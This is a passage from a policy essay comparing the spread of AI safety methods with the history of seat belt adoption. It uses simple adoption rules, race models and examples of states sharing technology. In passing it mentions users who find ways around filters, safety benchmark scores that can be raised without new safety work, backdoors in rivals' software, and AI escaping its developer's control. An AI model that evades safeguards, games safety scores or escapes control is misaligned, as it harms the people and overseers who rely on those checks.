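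Regulators can watch a few large developers more closely than police can watch millions of drivers. But a small number of companies can resist more effectively, as General Motors did in 1955. With open-weight models, safety again depends on many separate decisions, because everyone who runs a downloaded model must decide whether to add a filter.

### Cost, proof and skill

A lap belt cost Ford about $5 in 1956. The commercial effect of AI safety methods varies much more, from preference training, which made assistants easier to sell, to measures that make a product slower or less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of AI agents designed to explain their reasoning in a form people can read. Supervisors could more easily spot a dangerous plan, but the agents might work more slowly. The paper also says that some design choices may improve both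 safety and performance.

The cost can also rise as AI improves. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), developers divide their resources between performance and safety. A parameter, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 0.5 (an invented value), doubling performance while spending the same amount on safety multiplies the level of safety by:

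2^(−0.5) = about 0.71

If safety rises with the square root of spending (also an invented assumption), the developer must double its safety budget to return to the earlier level. A car maker that doubles an engine's power does not have to buy twice as many belts.

A larger difference is how well each method has been shown to work. Crash studies measured how much belts reduce the risk of death, but few AI safety methods have a comparable figure. *Safetywashing* (2024) questions whether safety benchmarks measure progress in safety, and urges researchers to work on problems that persist as models grow. Arbel also notes that many benchmark scores rise with a model's general ability. A developer could therefore report a better safety score by training a more capable model, without any new safety method.

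AI safeguards also face opponents who adapt. Crashes don't change in response to better seat belts, but people who want forbidden answers look for ways around a filter, so a test result from the day of release may be out of date a month later.

When the evidence for a safety method is weak, developers have an honest reason to wait, because a law could force them to spend money on a method that does not work. Weak evidence can also be an excuse, as it was for General Motors, which questioned belts but would not help pay for crash research.

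Drivers needed almost no skill to use seat belts, though manufacturers had to build strong mountings and test them. AI software is free to copy, but somebody must adapt it to the product and check it for mistakes. The largest developers have people who can do this, but smaller companies may not.

### The time available

The United States took decades to settle its rules on seat belts. The California report says that society has only a fraction of that time to do the same for AI.

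AI developers can also act faster than carmakers could, once they decide to or have to. Older cars without belts stayed on the road for a decade or more after the law required belts in new ones. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter for all its customers on the same day. Open-weight models are again the exception, because copies that people have already downloaded stay as they are, much like the older cars.

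### A simple rule for adoption

The following rule is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A person or company adopts a safety method when:

B + pF ≥ C

A company adopts a safety method when B + pF > C, where B is the private benefit of the method, p is the chance of a penalty for not using it, F is the size of the penalty and C is the cost of the method. Suppose B is 3, F is 50 and C is 10. If the chance of a penalty is 0.1, the left side is 3 + 5 = 8, which is less than 10, so the company doesn't adopt the method. If the chance is 0.2, the left side is 3 + 10 = 13, and the company adopts it. The threshold is a penalty chance of (10 − 3)/50, or 14%.

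A company's cost also depends on whether its rivals use the method. Suppose that 4 of the 10 is the direct cost of the method and 6 is business lost to rivals that don't use it. If every rival adopts the method, the cost falls to 4.

| Chance of a penalty | B + pF | Adopts if rivals do not (C = 10) | Adopts if rivals do (C = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | No | No |
| 0.1 | 8 | No | Yes |
| 0.2 | 13 | Yes | Yes |

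In the middle row, each company adopts the method only if it expects the others to. The same companies under the same law could therefore all use the method or all leave it out. A joint promise with public progress reports can help, as it did with automatic braking.

Customers can impose the penalty even if the government does not. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a game in which two teams choose each round whether to pay for safety precautions. If a team is caught skipping them, customers reject its product and it earns nothing. If the product is worth 50 and the precautions cost 10, the team earns more on average by taking them whenever the chance of being caught is above 20%, leaving aside any advantage from moving faster. Published tests and incident reports raise that chance.

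A government can also pay companies to adopt the method. A reward of 7 would raise the private benefit to 10 and persuade the company without any penalty. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), which also models technology races, finds that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is. A penalty could hold back a technology that turns out to be fairly harmless. But rewards cost public money, and some of it would go to companies that would have used the method anyway.

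### What the rule omits

Over a lifetime, B was far larger than C, so drivers would have worn belts without a law if they had followed this rule. Habit, mistaken beliefs and the small risk of any single trip kept them from doing so. The rule can describe their behavior only if B means the benefit they perceived.

The response to penalties is also hard to explain, because Germany's small fine changed behavior far more than its expected cost per trip would predict.

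Resistance to a safety measure can also be much stronger than its burden would suggest. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* says that lost usefulness is one important predictor of a measure's political feasibility, but may not explain most of it. The ignition interlock, for example, took drivers only a few seconds but still provoked a ban from Congress.

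Finally, the rule includes only the costs and benefits to the person or company deciding. If the method in the example prevented 40 worth of harm to outsiders, society would gain 43 for a cost of 10, but a company facing a 10% chance of a penalty would still refuse it. Better information could in principle have persuaded drivers, who were misjudging their own interests, but it will not persuade a company that has correctly worked out that most of the benefit would go to other people.

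### Whether a state gains by acting alone

Seat belt laws worked without an international mandate. Victoria's law protected people in Victoria whatever other governments did, so each country could pass its own law when it was ready.

AI differs from seat belts when its harm crosses borders. Suppose each of two states can spend 10 to control its own AI and prevent 12 in harm. If all that harm would have occurred at home, each state gains 2 by acting alone, as with belts. If half would have occurred in the other state, a state that acts alone spends 10 to save itself 6. Each gains 2 if both act, but would gain 6 if only the other did.

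Many AI harms are close to the first case. Fraud, fake images and faulty products hurt a state's own people, and China, the EU and California have all passed AI laws without waiting for the others. RAND's 2025 commentary on AI security noted that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. An AI system that escapes its developer's control or helps somebody make a biological weapon fits the second case, since the damage may spread far beyond the country where it was built.

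### Races between developers and states

A safe developer may also lose the race to an unsafe one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues. Each competitor has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which measures how likely it is to avoid disaster. The competitor with the highest capability minus safety wins.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one developer has a capability of 5 and its rival 4.6, that each one's score is its capability minus its safety level (from 0 to 1), and that both care only about winning. If both choose full safety, the leader wins by 4 to 3.6. But the rival can cut its safety to 0.5 and score 4.1, and the leader can respond by cutting its own to 0.8. If this continues until the rival has no safety at all, the leader must keep its safety below 0.4 to stay ahead, and it then wins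 with at least a 60% chance of disaster. In this example the leader's lead in capability limits how much safety it can keep, which resembles Anthropic's decision not to pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified AI race were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Playing an experimental game is very different from running a company or a government, but the result suggests that a warning about the risk may not be enough to restrain someone who is losing.

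In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate two reasons developers race, which are that speeding up improves a developer's chance of winning the commercial prize and that the developer bears only part of the added danger. In his main example, three companies race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same pace for all three, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

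Most of that gap comes from the prize. Removing the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap, but when Gan averages over both orders of removing the two causes, the prize accounts for 65%. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

The model also suggests that requiring more safety work could reduce the risk far less than a speed limit would. If every company devoted 25% of its computing to safety instead of 5% but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. Gan expects that the White House accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. Belt rules, by contrast, saved lives without having to slow the competition in horsepower.

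Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. His results therefore describe what would happen if companies raced this way, and are neither forecasts nor evidence that they do. When he lowers the starting risk to 25%, the prize accounts for 69% of the gap if he removes it first and 44% on average.

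In Gan's model, if every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, nobody could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. Real companies publish late and keep some research private. Giving away a safety method does not slow companies down in this way, because the company that gives it away can still win by moving faster.

### Whether rivals would share and trust a method

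Volvo lost little by helping other car makers build safer cars, but a state may be more reluctant to help a rival build safer AI, because many safety methods also make AI more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that sharing the technology of "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organizations "drive faster and more dangerously". Preference training can teach a model whatever values its developer chooses, and a test of hacking skills can also help train those skills.

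The risk is similar to the one Peltzman saw in seat belts, but states might respond more strongly than drivers did. If a method halved the danger of each AI system, and states then put three times as many systems into weapons and power grids (invented figures), the total danger would rise by half. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* poses the same problem in a thought experiment where every company and government learns a cheap method that aligns many but not all AI systems.

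RAND also considers the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway, and replies that even a few months' lead could matter if progress becomes much faster. That may be true of methods that improve performance, but it is a weak reason to withhold one that mainly prevents accidents, since an accident in China could harm Americans too.

States have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. The United States did not share them with Pakistan, partly because it feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons more ready for use.

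Sharing more complex methods requires more trust. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Ding, which found that sharing complicated nuclear safety technology requires close technical cooperation that may expose each side's secrets. A free paper may therefore be enough to pass on a simple filter, but not a method that depends on years of experience inside one company.

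The recipient also has reasons for caution. A car maker could test a Volvo belt by pulling on it until it broke, but software from a rival may contain a backdoor, a hidden way to control it or get around its protections. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest developing shared tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They think rivals can cooperate most safely on ways to verify each other's claims and on common procedures, such as a shared definition of an AI incident. These reveal less than joint work on computing infrastructure or tests for dangerous capabilities.

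### Market access, treaties and verification

A state can influence foreign developers by controlling what they may sell in its market. Arbel points out that American tax advantages for energy-efficient products led Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers to redesign goods for American buyers. Similarly, Anthropic already watermarks Claude's text everywhere because of the EU's marking rules. But controlling market access gives a state no influence over a foreign military system, or over a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory.

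A treaty could cover those systems if states were willing to sign one. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An agreement on AI development would be harder to check than a seat belt law. An inspector can check for seat belts by opening a car door, but a safeguard in a data center isn't visible, and an inspector who looks for it may also learn how the building is protected.

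Bucknall and colleagues discuss checking how much computing power a developer uses, which would reveal less about the model itself. The methods were still at an early stage in 2025 and would have to withstand tampering. Bucknall and colleagues also describe the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of limited resolution, so each side could check what the treaty covered without seeing everything else.

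In the adoption rule, better verification raises the chance that a state or company is caught, and losing a market can be the penalty, but neither helps much without the other.

### Whether free methods would go unused

By 1980, seat belts were cheap, proven and already in most American cars, and they protected the person who fastened them. Still, most American drivers did not wear one. An AI safeguard may cost more, have weaker evidence behind it and mainly protect people outside the company that adopts it, and that company may fall behind its rivals. Since most drivers would not take two seconds to protect themselves, it seems optimistic to expect companies to give up sales to protect others. Most image generators in the 2025 audit left no machine-readable mark on their images, though free tools for marking existed.

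The strongest objection to the comparison is that AI companies differ from drivers. An AI company employs specialists, plans years ahead and can lose large customers after a bad failure. It also has to decide only once, not on every trip, so forgetfulness and discomfort hardly matter. Companies adopted preference training without a law, and most of the largest ones published safety frameworks before California required them. Car makers also fitted pretensioners without a specific rule requiring them, at a time when crash ratings rewarded the improvement.

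This reply is convincing for methods that improve the product or that customers can see in a rating. It fails for methods that mainly protect outsiders and slow the company down, because a well-run company knows best how much it would lose by using them. Stability control falls in between, since it protected the buyer but spread slowly until the government required it.
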